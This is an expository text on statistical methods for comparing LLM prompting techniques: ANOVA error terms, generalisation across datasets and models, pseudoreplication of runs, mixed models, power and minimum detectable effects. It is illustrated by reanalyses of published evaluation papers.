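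In *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination of Large Language Models*, Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 40 questions from each of three datasets, using the original wording and rewordings by GPT-4. They scored the answers with F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy and is unrelated to the F in ANOVA. For each dataset, they ran a two-way ANOVA with model and wording as factors, and reported the model effect with 3 and 36 degrees of freedom. The last two columns are recalculated.

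| Dataset | Printed F(3, 36) | Printed p | p with 9 error degrees of freedom | p with 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction | 7.0 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.0008 |
| Sports Understanding | 35.9 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 163.6 | 3.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.62 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ |

All three printed p-values match 9 error degrees of freedom, apart from rounding, and none is close to the value for 36. GPT-4 reworded each of the 40 questions in a dataset three times, producing 120 new questions and giving each question four wordings, including the original. The 9 probably comes from scoring four models on these four wordings, which makes a grid of 16 scores with (4 − 1)(4 − 1) = 9 error degrees of freedom. The 36 may be the 40 questions minus the four models, though the paper does not explain it.

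If so, the software ran the right test and the error is only in the write-up. The three results are significant either way, but a reader who trusts the 36 will think the comparison rests on far more data than it does. For a weaker effect, the difference could change the conclusion. An F of 3.3 would be significant with 36 error degrees of freedom (threshold 2.9) but not with 9 (threshold 3.9). Yousefi and colleagues also report that their scores passed a test of normality, but with 16 scores that is weak reassurance, for the reason Demšar gives.

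The name a paper gives its test sometimes needs checking. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) had a model explain the treatment plans of 200 fertility patients under three prompts: zero-shot, few-shot with randomly chosen examples, and few-shot with examples selected by doctors. Doctors and GPT-4o then graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers call their test a one-way ANOVA, even though the same 200 cases appear under all three prompts. "One-way" could mean that they were interested in only one factor and properly included the cases in the model.

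Liu and colleagues seem to have ignored the pairing in their ANOVA of GPT-4o's grades. Nearly all of the grades were 4, and the reported means and standard deviations for clinical accuracy imply that four, five and eight of the 200 grades under the three prompts were 3. Treating all 600 grades as independent gives F = 0.79, which matches the paper. Including the cases as a factor would give either 0.76 or at least 0.81, depending on how often the low grades fell on the same patient. Ignoring the pairing did little harm, because GPT-4o's grades hardly varied from case to case and the follow-up comparisons between prompts were paired. In the grid by Krazius and colleagues, where scores differ by thirty points between datasets, the same omission reduced F from 2.89 to 0.19.

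### ANOVA as a description

ANOVA can also describe the scores in the grid without drawing conclusions about a wider population, and this requires no error degrees of freedom. Dividing each factor's sum of squares by the total sum of squares gives the share of the variation associated with that factor.

In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ANOVA to test whether a model's answer depends more on the reasoning text it reads or on the model itself. Seven models each wrote out their reasoning on a set of questions. Each model then answered the questions once with each of the seven sets of reasoning, giving a 7 × 7 grid with one score per cell. The questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers chose ones on which people disagree, with 100 human judgements for each.

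On the MNLI dataset, the reasoning text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy and the model for 0.1%. For a measure of how closely a model's probabilities matched the spread of human opinion, the text accounted for 8.7% of the variation and the model for 83.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that written reasoning determines which answer a model picks but has little influence on how it distributes probability among the alternatives. They suggest that the text accounts for so much of the variation in accuracy because the reasoning usually ends by stating its answer outright. When they cut the texts off at 90% of their length, that share fell to 65.2%.

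Chen and colleagues' ANOVA includes only main effects, and they state that any interaction goes into the residual. The models' probabilities do not change between runs, so on these questions the residual is entirely interaction. It was 0.4% for accuracy and 8.1% for the match with human opinion, small enough that the two main effects describe the grid well. A grid of this size would have had 36 error degrees of freedom for a test, but they reported percentages because they wanted to know how much each factor contributed.

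A factor's share of the variation depends strongly on which levels a study includes. In the grid of four methods and six datasets, the method accounts for 2.8% of the variation, the dataset for 92.5% and the residual for 4.8%. The method's share is small mainly because the chosen datasets differ so much in difficulty, so it is not evidence that the choice of prompt hardly matters. On the three datasets of middling difficulty (Logical Fallacy Detection, Social IQA and Fact Checker), the method accounts for 40% of the variation, even though the gap between the best and worst method is almost the same, at 5.0 points compared with 4.3 on all six.

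## Should a prompting effect be judged against variation between runs, questions, datasets or models?

The error term in an ANOVA determines which claim the test can support. A grid with one score per cell has only one error term, the leftover variation among the cells. Researchers who repeat each evaluation, or who keep answers to individual questions, have several to choose from. They can compare the gap between two methods with its variation from run to run, question to question, dataset to dataset or model to model. The gap may be significant against one of these but not another.

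### Expected mean squares

Suppose researchers test *a* methods on *b* datasets and run every cell *n* times. If the datasets stand for a wider population, the model for each score is

Y_ijk = μ + α_i + D_j + (αD)_ij + ε_ijk.

As before, α_i is the main effect of method i. D_j is how far scores on dataset j lie above or below average, (αD)_ij is the interaction between method and dataset, and ε_ijk is the variation between runs. Because the datasets are random, the interactions are random too, with variance σ²_αD. The variance between runs is σ².

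The expected mean square is the average value a mean square would take if researchers repeated the whole study many times. It depends on whether they would keep the same datasets each time or draw new ones.

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value, datasets fixed | Expected value, datasets random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | a − 1 | σ² + M | σ² + nσ²_αD + M |
| Method × dataset | (a − 1)(b − 1) | σ² + I | σ² + nσ²_αD |
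| Between runs | ab(n − 1) | σ² | σ² |

M is bn Σα_i²/(a − 1), which is zero if the methods are equally good on average, and I is the contribution of the interactions among the fixed datasets. A suitable error term has the same expected value as the method mean square when M is zero. This is the variation between runs if the datasets are fixed, and the method-by-dataset interaction if they are random, because the random draw of datasets then affects the methods' averages.

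Using the wrong error term can produce many false positives. Suppose two methods are equally good on average over all datasets, and the variance of the interaction between method and dataset equals the variance between runs, σ². Researchers run each method five times on each of three datasets. The expected mean square for method is then σ² + 5σ², six times the variance between runs. If the researchers test the difference between methods against the variation between runs, they will find a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%. More runs make this worse because the interaction variance is multiplied by the number of runs.

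Testing more than one model allows more kinds of claim. Two methods, three datasets and two models make 12 cells, and five runs of each make 60 scores. The runs provide 12 × 4 = 48 degrees of freedom within cells, but these help only with the narrowest claim, which is about the same questions, datasets and models that were tested.

| The claim extends to | Error term | Error degrees of freedom | F needed for p = 0.05 |
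|---|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same questions | Runs within cells | 48 | 4.0 |
| New questions of the same kinds | Method × question | 597, with 200 questions per dataset | 3.9 |
| New datasets | Method × dataset | 2 | 18.5 |
| New models | Method × model | 1 | 161 |
| New datasets and new models | A combination of three interactions | At most 3 | At least 10.1 |

When both datasets and models are random, the method mean square includes chance variation from both, and no single mean square in the ANOVA has a matching expected value. Statisticians construct one by adding the method-by-dataset and method-by-model mean squares and subtracting the three-way interaction mean square, since the three-way variation would otherwise be counted twice. They then approximate its degrees of freedom, which cannot exceed three in this design. To generalize to new datasets and models, researchers therefore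 need to test more of both, regardless of how many runs they do.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the mistake of treating a random factor as fixed, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs in a task such as spelling. Another believes the opposite, and in fact there is no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. By luck, each picks words that slightly favor their own belief. With enough participants, both find a significant difference, in opposite directions.

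Each result is correct for the words in that study, and testing more people would only confirm it. But neither researcher accounted for chance in the choice of words, so neither has good evidence about nouns and verbs in general. A prompting study can have the same problem with its choice of datasets or the exact wording of a prompt.

Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a counting task varied with how the task was set up. They asked it to count how often a word such as "mango" appeared in a list containing only two different words, using 500 random lists for each version. On 20-word lists, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. With the question first, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. Keeping the original words but making "mango" 70% of the list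 on average, instead of half, lowered it to 30.8%.

The usual formula gives the 48.2% a margin of error of 4.4 points. This accounts for variation between random lists, but not for changes in the wording or in the words to count. Ball and colleagues therefore treat it as only a lower bound on the real margin for a claim such as "GPT-4 can count with this accuracy". They add that experience with people is a poor guide to which changes will matter, since a person who can count mangoes can also count airedales. GPT-4 is an old model and its accuracies may not carry over to current models, but the statistical argument still applies to them.

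Comparisons of prompting methods have this problem too, because every method has to be worded in some way. If researchers test each method in only one wording, the gap between the methods depends partly on which wordings they happened to choose. Moving the list in front of the question changed GPT-4's accuracy by 28 points, while the largest gap between any two averages in the table by Krazius and colleagues is 4.3.

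### When fixed datasets are enough

Researchers can legitimately limit a claim to a fixed set of questions or datasets if they say so. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where a learner only needs to answer those questions. Similarly, a company that wants a prompt for six tasks of its own can ignore how the methods might do on a seventh. Results from six benchmarks would support "RAG improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these six benchmarks" much better than "RAG improves accuracy".

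Papers on methods usually aim to show that one method is better in general. To support that claim, according to Wankmüller (2022) in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, researchers would define a population of processing systems (complete pipelines that can use either method), draw a random sample of them, run each one once with method A and once with method B, and average the differences. Instead, they often compare the methods in one or a few systems and generalize from the result. Wankmüller likens the worst cases to treating one person, comparing them with a different, untreated person, and attributing the whole difference to the treatment.

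Wankmüller wrote about trained models. For prompting, a system would be a language model together with its settings, the prompt's wording and the method used to extract its answers. Nobody has a list of all such systems to sample from at random.

Datasets are rarely a random sample either. Krazius and colleagues chose their six to cover several kinds of reasoning. An interval that treats the datasets as random assumes they were drawn from a hypothetical population of similar datasets. It may be too wide if they were chosen for variety, because the gap between two methods may then vary more than it would in a random sample, or too narrow if they are popular benchmarks that resemble one another. The interval is therefore only a rough guide to how the average gap might change with another selection of the same kind, but it is still more relevant to a general claim than one that ignores the choice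 of datasets.

### RAG against zero-shot prompting

In the table by Krazius and colleagues, RAG with 300 examples leads zero-shot prompting by 3.8 points on average. Whether this lead is significant depends on the error term.

For a claim about other datasets, the data are the six gaps: +11.5, +7.5, −0.5, −2.5, +1.0 and +6.0 points. Their mean is 3.8 points and their standard deviation is 5.4, so the standard error of the mean is 5.4/√6 = 2.2. This gives t = 1.75 with five degrees of freedom, p = 0.14 and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 9.5 points. An ANOVA of these two methods that uses the method-by-dataset interaction as its error term gives the same p-value.

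A claim about similar questions from the same six datasets can be tested on all 1,200 items. RAG got 46 more of them right. McNemar's z is 46 divided by the square root of the number of discordant items (those only one method got right), so p is below 0.05 if there are fewer than about 550. Given the two accuracies, there can be at most 566. If the two methods' successes were independent within each dataset, about 411 items would be discordant and p would be 0.02. Two prompts for the same model normally agree more often than that, which lowers p. With 250 discordant items, for example, p would be 0.004 and the 95% interval would run from 1.3 to 6.4 points.

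So the gain is almost certainly significant over items but not over datasets, and both results are right. RAG would probably score higher again on 1,200 new questions of the same six kinds, but it might not on six other datasets. Arithmetic and logical fallacies account for 83% of the total gain, while on Navigate, BoolQ and Social IQA the two methods are within 2.5 points of each other. Assuming the gaps are normally distributed, the six observed gaps are compatible with anything from an 11-point loss to a 19-point gain on a single new dataset.

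More questions per dataset would not help much. If 250 items are discordant, the random choice of test questions accounts for about a third of the variance among the six gaps. With unlimited questions, the interval for other datasets would still extend about 4.5 points either side of the average, compared with 5.6 now.

RAG with 300 examples was chosen for this comparison only because it had the highest average of the ten configurations, so both p-values are also somewhat too small. Averaging the three versions of RAG avoids this selection and gives a lead over zero-shot prompting of 2.6 points, with t = 1.49 and p = 0.20 over the six datasets.

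### Four tests of the same syllogisms

The choice of unit of analysis can matter more than the choice between a t-test and a rank test. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed from their premises, using four prompting methods at three temperatures. The models were right 79.1% of the time with few-shot prompting, which gave them four solved examples, and 82.7% of the time with zero-shot prompting. The researchers used four tests to look for an effect of prompting.

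| Test | Comparison | Data | p | p corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Few-shot v zero-shot | 6,720 pairs of answers | below 0.0001 | |
| Paired t | Few-shot v zero-shot | 42 pairs of accuracies | 0.017 | 0.0495 |
| Wilcoxon signed-ranks | Few-shot v zero-shot | 42 pairs of accuracies | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Friedman | All four methods | Ranked accuracies | 0.36 | |

The Friedman result is consistent with the others, since the test covers all four methods and the other two did about as well as zero-shot prompting. The t-test and the Wilcoxon test also give similar corrected p-values, though they fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

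The McNemar test and the t-test both measure a difference in accuracy, although Poddar and colleagues suggest that the first detects a change in which problems the models solve and the second a fall in the average. Zero-shot prompting alone was right in 786 cases and few-shot prompting alone in 546. The surplus of 240 out of 6,720 is 3.6 percentage points, the same gap that the t-test is applied to. If each method alone had been right in the same number of cases, the McNemar test would have found no difference, even if the methods solved different problems. Zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting disagreed in 763 cases, but these split 389 to 374, and the McNemar test gave p = 0.61.

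The main difference between the McNemar test and the t-test is the number of observations that each treats as independent. The t-test uses 42 differences, one for each of the 14 models at each of three temperatures. Temperature had almost no effect on average accuracy. At temperatures above zero, the researchers also took a majority vote over as many as ten answers, which removes much of the randomness that temperature adds. If each model's difference is the same at all three temperatures, there are only 14 independent differences. The t-test then has 13 degrees of freedom instead of 41, t falls from 2.5 to about 1.4, and p rises to about 0.18. If the temperatures are partly independent, t will usually lie between these two values.

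The McNemar test treats all 6,720 pairs of answers as independent. The pairs come from 14 models answering 160 syllogisms at three temperatures, but the syllogisms are only 40 arguments, each in four versions. Poddar and colleagues rewrote each argument with nonsense words, with its premises in reverse order, and with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 52% of the time.

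The z value is 6.6 if all 6,720 pairs are treated as independent. If the three temperatures are treated as exact repetitions, it falls to 3.8, which is still highly significant. If the four versions of each argument are treated as exact repetitions too, it falls to 1.9, with p = 0.06. This last calculation understates the evidence in one respect, because the weaker models often changed their verdict between versions. But it still treats the 14 models' results as independent, which overstates the evidence because all the models judged the same 40 arguments.

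The 40 arguments are the natural units of analysis for a claim about these 14 models, but a claim about language models in general should be judged against variation between models, and by that standard the evidence that few-shot prompting hurts is weak. Poddar and colleagues conclude that the effect of the prompting method seems to depend on the model. Six of the 14 models scored above 95% overall, which left little room for any method to improve them.

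### Counting runs as participants

In statistics, pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. This is easy to do with language models, because a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times.

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, compared six models with 598 people from the United States, Mexico and Chile who had rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four situations. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person from one of these countries. The researchers ran each prompt 190 times on each model and treated each run as one participant. This produced 164,160 ratings from 864 combinations of model and prompt.

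The runs were often nearly identical. On a six-point scale, the models playing an American effectively used 2.8 points on average, while the Americans used 4.9. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the human study's ANOVA on the models' ratings, F was far larger than it had been for people, and every interaction was significant, even though the effects explained little of the variation. They recognised that this happened because they had defined the runs as independent observations, although near-deterministic answers behave like repeated measurements of one participant.

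They switched to the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of ratings. This test also assumes that the observations are independent, so the switch does not address dependence between them. With hundreds of runs of each prompt, even a slight but consistent difference between two prompts becomes statistically significant.

A sample size of 190 doesn't guarantee stable results either. The researchers drew pairs of samples from a pool of 300 answers to one prompt, compared each pair with the Mann–Whitney test, and looked for the smallest sample size at which none of 20 comparisons was significant. Two samples from the same pool will differ significantly about 5% of the time at any size, so it is largely a matter of luck whether all 20 comparisons are non-significant.

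Whether the runs are independent depends on the claim. 190 separate runs count as 190 observations if the claim is about how one model answers one exact prompt, even if the answers look similar, but they are only repetitions if the claim is about how language models portray Americans or Mexicans. The units are then the six models, the four situations and the wordings of the prompt. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues used English instead of Spanish prompts for the Mexican and Chilean roles, all six models came closer to the human pattern overall, which repeated runs in Spanish could not have revealed.

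### Splitting the noise

The variance of an average gap between two methods has a separate part for each source of variation. With b datasets, n questions per dataset and r runs of each question, it is

Var(average gap) = σ²_dataset/b + σ²_question/(bn) + σ²_run/(bnr).

Each σ² measures how much the gap varies at that level. The uncertainty of a claim about the same questions includes only the last term, a claim about similar questions includes the last two, and a claim about other datasets includes all three. More runs per question shrink only the last term, and more questions per dataset shrink only the last two.

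Wang studied those last two terms for comparisons between models, under the names data noise and prediction noise. For a model's score A on question x with random seed ε,

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The noise in a model's benchmark score has two parts. Data noise is the variation between questions in the model's average score, and prediction noise is the variation between repeated answers to the same question. If a model always gets the same questions right and the others wrong, all its noise is data noise. If it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, all its noise is prediction noise. The same split applies to the difference between two models or two prompts.

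In paired comparisons between models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, its standard error was typically more than twice as large. The relative size of the two depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

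A paired test with one answer per question already includes both kinds of noise, so it can be valid for a claim about similar questions without repeated runs. Researchers need repeated runs to separate the two kinds of noise and to reduce prediction noise.

Other sources of variation stay hidden because researchers never vary them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied two of these, the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge, which is a language model that grades the answers. Messing treats questions and wordings as random, and models as fixed, because researchers usually select them deliberately. Without the terms for models, judges and temperature, the variance of an average score over N questions, V wordings and R runs is

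σ²_question/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_question×wording/(NV) + σ²_run/(NVR).

The second term does not contain N, so if researchers use a single wording, the full variance from wording remains no matter how many questions they add. The same applies to judges. More data can then make an interval less reliable, because the interval narrows around a result specific to one judge and one wording. In one simulation, three language models judged matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, under five wordings of the instructions. Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge and one wording, and with 2,000 matches these intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

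The largest source of variation differs from task to task. On 141 answers by four models to 36 safety prompts, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions accounted for most of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off and Messing excluded it. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. These results and the 28-point change in GPT-4's counting accuracy suggest that no standard allowance for wording will suit every task. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies each factor to find out which ones matter.

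Krazius and colleagues used an answer key instead of judges, but they didn't vary the wording of the basic prompt within a method. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the random variation between runs, but it doesn't show what other reasonable prompts or settings would have produced. Runs can still differ at temperature zero, and Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

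### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates fixed and random effects together, and it can use individual answers instead of the averages in a grid. It also handles missing cells and unequal numbers of questions more easily than a standard ANOVA. Keller and colleagues recommend the generalized linear mixed model, a version for right-or-wrong answers. In their tests on 22 language models, it estimated generalized accuracy more efficiently than simpler methods and showed how difficult each question was.

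The result depends on which random effects the researchers include. A random intercept for the language model lets some models score higher than others under every prompt, while a random slope lets the effect of a prompt differ between models. With intercepts alone, the analysis assumes that a prompt helps or hurts every model by the same amount.

Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, used a mixed model without random slopes to compare ways of asking language models for product recommendations. In this part of the study, they tried a simple baseline and 20 other prompts with five inexpensive language models. The task was to rank ten items for each of 1,600 users from eight datasets. Their equation was

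acc_i = β_0 + Σ β_j I(prompt_i = j) + γ_user(i) + γ_llm(i) + γ_metric(i) + ε_i.

Here acc_i is one accuracy score, β_0 is the baseline's average and β_j is the advantage of prompt j over the baseline. I(prompt_i = j) is 1 if the score came from prompt j and 0 otherwise. The three γ terms are random intercepts for the user, the language model and the accuracy measure, and ε_i is the remaining error. Each user belongs to one dataset, so the user intercepts absorb differences in difficulty between datasets. But the equation has no interaction terms, so each prompt's advantage is the same for every dataset and language model.

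Suppose there are m language models, with n scores each for every prompt. With equal numbers of scores and intercepts only, the variance of an estimated advantage is 2σ²/(mn), where σ² is the variance of ε_i. Adding random slopes for the language models changes it to

σ²_slope/m + 2σ²/(mn),

where σ²_slope is the variance of the prompt's advantage between language models. With 1,600 users and two accuracy measures, n is 3,200, so the second term is tiny. The first term may be much larger, and the equation of Kusano and colleagues leaves it out. The two accuracy measures also come from the same ranking, so counting them as separate observations makes the data look more plentiful than they are.

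Kusano and colleagues found that three prompts were significantly better than the baseline across all datasets and language models. ReAct tells the model to alternate between observation, thought and action, Step-Back tells it to consider the principles behind the question, and Rephrase tells it to restate and expand the task. The table gives their gains in nDCG@3, a score from 0 to 1 for how high the right item ranks among the top three. The last two columns come from a t-test that treats the language models as a random sample, run on the five gains calculated from the published scores.

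| Gain over baseline | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4 | Nova Lite | Average | t(4) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.029 | +0.056 | −0.063 | −0.004 | −0.020 | 0.000 | 0.0 | above 0.9 |
| Step-Back | +0.018 | +0.042 | +0.028 | +0.019 | −0.041 | +0.013 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Rephrase | +0.023 | +0.028 | +0.013 | +0.012 | +0.009 | +0.017 | 4.7 | 0.009 |

Rephrase helped all five language models by similar amounts, which is reasonable evidence that it would help similar models, although it was one of 20 prompts tested. Step-Back helped four models and hurt one. ReAct was the best prompt for two models and the worst for GPT-4o-mini, which ranked three items or fewer in about a fifth of its answers. The researchers filled in the rest of those rankings at random.

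A missing random slope cannot fully explain why ReAct was significantly better in the mixed model, because its average gain is zero. With equal numbers of scores, the mixed model's equation would estimate ReAct's advantage as the simple average over language models, users and measures. The average percentage gain across both accuracy measures was slightly negative, at −0.3%. Kusano and colleagues suggest that the two strongest language models may have influenced the estimates more, but the equation weights every score equally. The positive result must depend on some selection or weighting of the data that the equation doesn't describe.

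With one average score per cell and no missing cells, a random slope for datasets gives the same test as the method-by-dataset interaction in an ANOVA. For RAG against zero-shot prompting, it would again give t = 1.75 with five degrees of freedom. Software does not always adjust for the small number of datasets or language models. Kusano and colleagues used the Wald test, which assumes the estimated variances are exact and uses a significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. With random slopes for five language models, the threshold should be about 2.78.

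## How large must an effect be for a small comparison to detect it?

RAG's average lead of 3.8 points over zero-shot prompting across the six datasets was not statistically significant. The standard error of that average is 2.2 points, and with only six datasets the lead must exceed 2.57 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, to reach p = 0.05. If the true average lead over all similar datasets were 3.8 points, only about 30% of studies like this one would find a statistically significant lead.

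This 30% is the test's power, the probability that it reaches significance when an effect of a given size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. With plenty of data, an estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

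minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error.

With six datasets, the standard error is only a rough estimate, so its multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.5. This makes the minimum detectable effect 7.7 points, twice RAG's observed lead.

Power calculations are mainly useful for planning. Card, Henderson and colleagues (*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2020) warn that power calculated from a study's own estimate only restates its p-value. The 30% power estimate therefore adds no evidence about RAG, but it shows that repeating the study with six new datasets would be a poor way to settle the question.

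### More questions or more datasets

The variance of an average gain, split earlier into three sources, needs only two terms here: one for datasets and one that combines questions and runs. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gains between datasets, and s² the variance of the paired difference on a single item. With D datasets of n items each, the variance is

Var(average gain) = τ²/D + s²/(Dn).

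The random-effects model in meta-analysis has the same structure, with studies in place of datasets (Borenstein, Hedges and Rothstein, 2007, *Meta-Analysis*). Adding questions or runs does not change τ²/D, so in a comparison with few datasets, more testing on those datasets cannot lower the minimum detectable effect below the floor that τ²/D sets.

In the results from Krazius and colleagues, RAG's six gains over zero-shot prompting have a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Removing the variation due to the choice of questions, again assuming 250 discordant items, gives a rough estimate of 4.3 points for τ. The table gives the minimum detectable effect at 80% power under these assumptions.

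| Datasets | 200 questions in each | Unlimited questions in each | 1,200 questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 15.9 points |
| 6 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 18 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

With three datasets, a method would have to raise average accuracy by about 17 points for the test to detect the improvement reliably. With six, this minimum falls by more than half, to 7.7 points, partly because the significance threshold drops from 4.3 standard errors to 2.6. Adding unlimited questions to those six datasets would lower the minimum only to 6.2 points, while doubling the number of datasets to twelve would lower it to 4.8.

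A study limited to 1,200 questions can detect smaller gains by spreading them over more datasets. It can detect a gain of 5.5 points with twelve datasets of 100 questions, compared with 7.7 points with six datasets of 200. Each dataset's score is noisier, but there are more scores to average. This calculation ignores the cost of preparing a new dataset, which may well exceed the cost of running a few hundred more questions.

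Detecting a true gain of 3.8 points takes about 18 datasets, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 60. Detecting RAG's true gain probably takes more than 18, because RAG with 300 examples had the best average of ten configurations and luck probably contributed to its lead.

All of these figures depend on a standard deviation estimated from only six gains. If the gains are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 3.3 to 13.2 points. The minimum detectable effect for six datasets of 200 questions could therefore be between 4.8 and 19 points, and detecting 3.8 points could take between 9 and about 95 datasets. A pilot study of six datasets can show that a design is far too small, but it can't precisely estimate how large the next one should be. Gains from earlier papers on similar methods would help narrow the range.

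Small samples of models have the same problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a correlation across six models, but estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29.

### The floor of exact rank tests

When there are few datasets, the exact Wilcoxon signed-ranks test also cannot give a very low p-value, however large the gains are. The test assumes that if the methods are equally good, each gain is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2^D patterns of wins and losses on D datasets are equally likely. In the most extreme result, one method wins on every dataset. Two of the patterns fit this description, one for each method, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^D.

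| Datasets | Smallest possible p | Result needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | Impossible |
| 5 | 0.063 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.031 | One method wins on all six |
| 7 | 0.016 | One method wins on all seven, or loses only one of the two closest contests |
| 8 | 0.008 | The ranks of the losses add up to 3 or less |

A 30-point gain on each of five datasets would still give p = 0.063. RAG lost to zero-shot prompting on two of the six datasets, Navigate and BoolQ, and the comparison across all six gives p = 0.22.

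The floor makes the test weaker than the t-test in small studies. If the gains have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, a method needs a true average gain of about 9.6 points to have an 80% chance of winning on all six datasets. The t-test has the same chance of detecting a true average gain of 7.7 points. It is more sensitive because it assumes that the gains are normally distributed, but six gains are too few to check that assumption.

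Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini was better at deciding which medical papers belonged in a review when the prompt included a separate classifier's assessment of each paper. They ran each version 15 times on each of eight datasets, but sensibly treated the eight datasets as the sample. The F1 score rose by an average of 0.011, with p = 0.008. That is the smallest p-value the test can give with eight datasets (2/2^8), so the score must have improved on all eight. The p-value is low because the improvement was consistent, even though it was small.

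The assessment also reduced the reading left for human reviewers, with p = 0.039. With eight datasets, this is the highest p-value below 0.05 that the test can produce, and the next is 0.055. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha estimate that their test has 80% power to detect an average gain of 1.05 standard deviations of the gains. This is a little optimistic, since even a t-test on eight normally distributed gains needs an average of 1.16 standard deviations for the same power.

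### Counting questions instead of datasets

A claim limited to similar questions from the same datasets needs a smaller effect, because it leaves out τ²/D. If the methods disagree on a proportion π of the items and the true gap is δ, the variance of the paired difference on an item is π − δ². The minimum detectable effect is then the value of δ that satisfies

δ = 2.80 × √((π − δ²)/n).

The table shows this for two rates of discordance.

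| Items | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | None |
| 150 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 200 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

With 20 items, the exact McNemar test cannot reliably detect any gap if the methods disagree on only 10% or 20% of questions. To reach p = 0.05, it needs at least six discordant items, which are questions that only one method answers correctly. The signed-ranks test has a similar minimum for datasets. A set of 20 will contain six or more discordant items only about 1% of the time at 10% discordance and about 20% of the time at 20% discordance. Even if every disagreement favoured the better method, that method would need a true lead of about 37 points for the test to have 80% power. On Navigate, the few-shot prompts with 200 and 300 examples disagreed on six questions and split them 5–1, but only a 6–0 split would have been significant.

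To plan a comparison, researchers need to estimate how often the methods will disagree. Wang found that for pairs of language models answering each question once, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 75% accuracy this is 0.19, so the 20% column is a reasonable starting point. Two prompts for the same model may disagree less, and running both prompts on a few spare questions would give a better estimate.

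If two methods are discordant (one right, the other wrong) on 20% of questions, the smallest gap a 200-question comparison can detect is 8.7 points. Of RAG's six gaps over zero-shot prompting, only the 11.5-point gap on arithmetic is larger than that. Pooling all 1,200 questions, of which 250 are discordant, lowers the minimum detectable gap to 3.7 points. For a claim about new datasets, the minimum is about twice as large.

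Miller gives a more general formula, which allows for several answers to each question. If the two methods each answer every question K times, the number of questions needed is

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the methods, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each method's repeated answers. Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and assumes that the answers never vary. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. If the answers do vary, detecting the same gap takes more questions. With σ_A² and σ_B² both at 1/6, as in another of Miller's examples, it would take about 3,900 questions with one answer per question.

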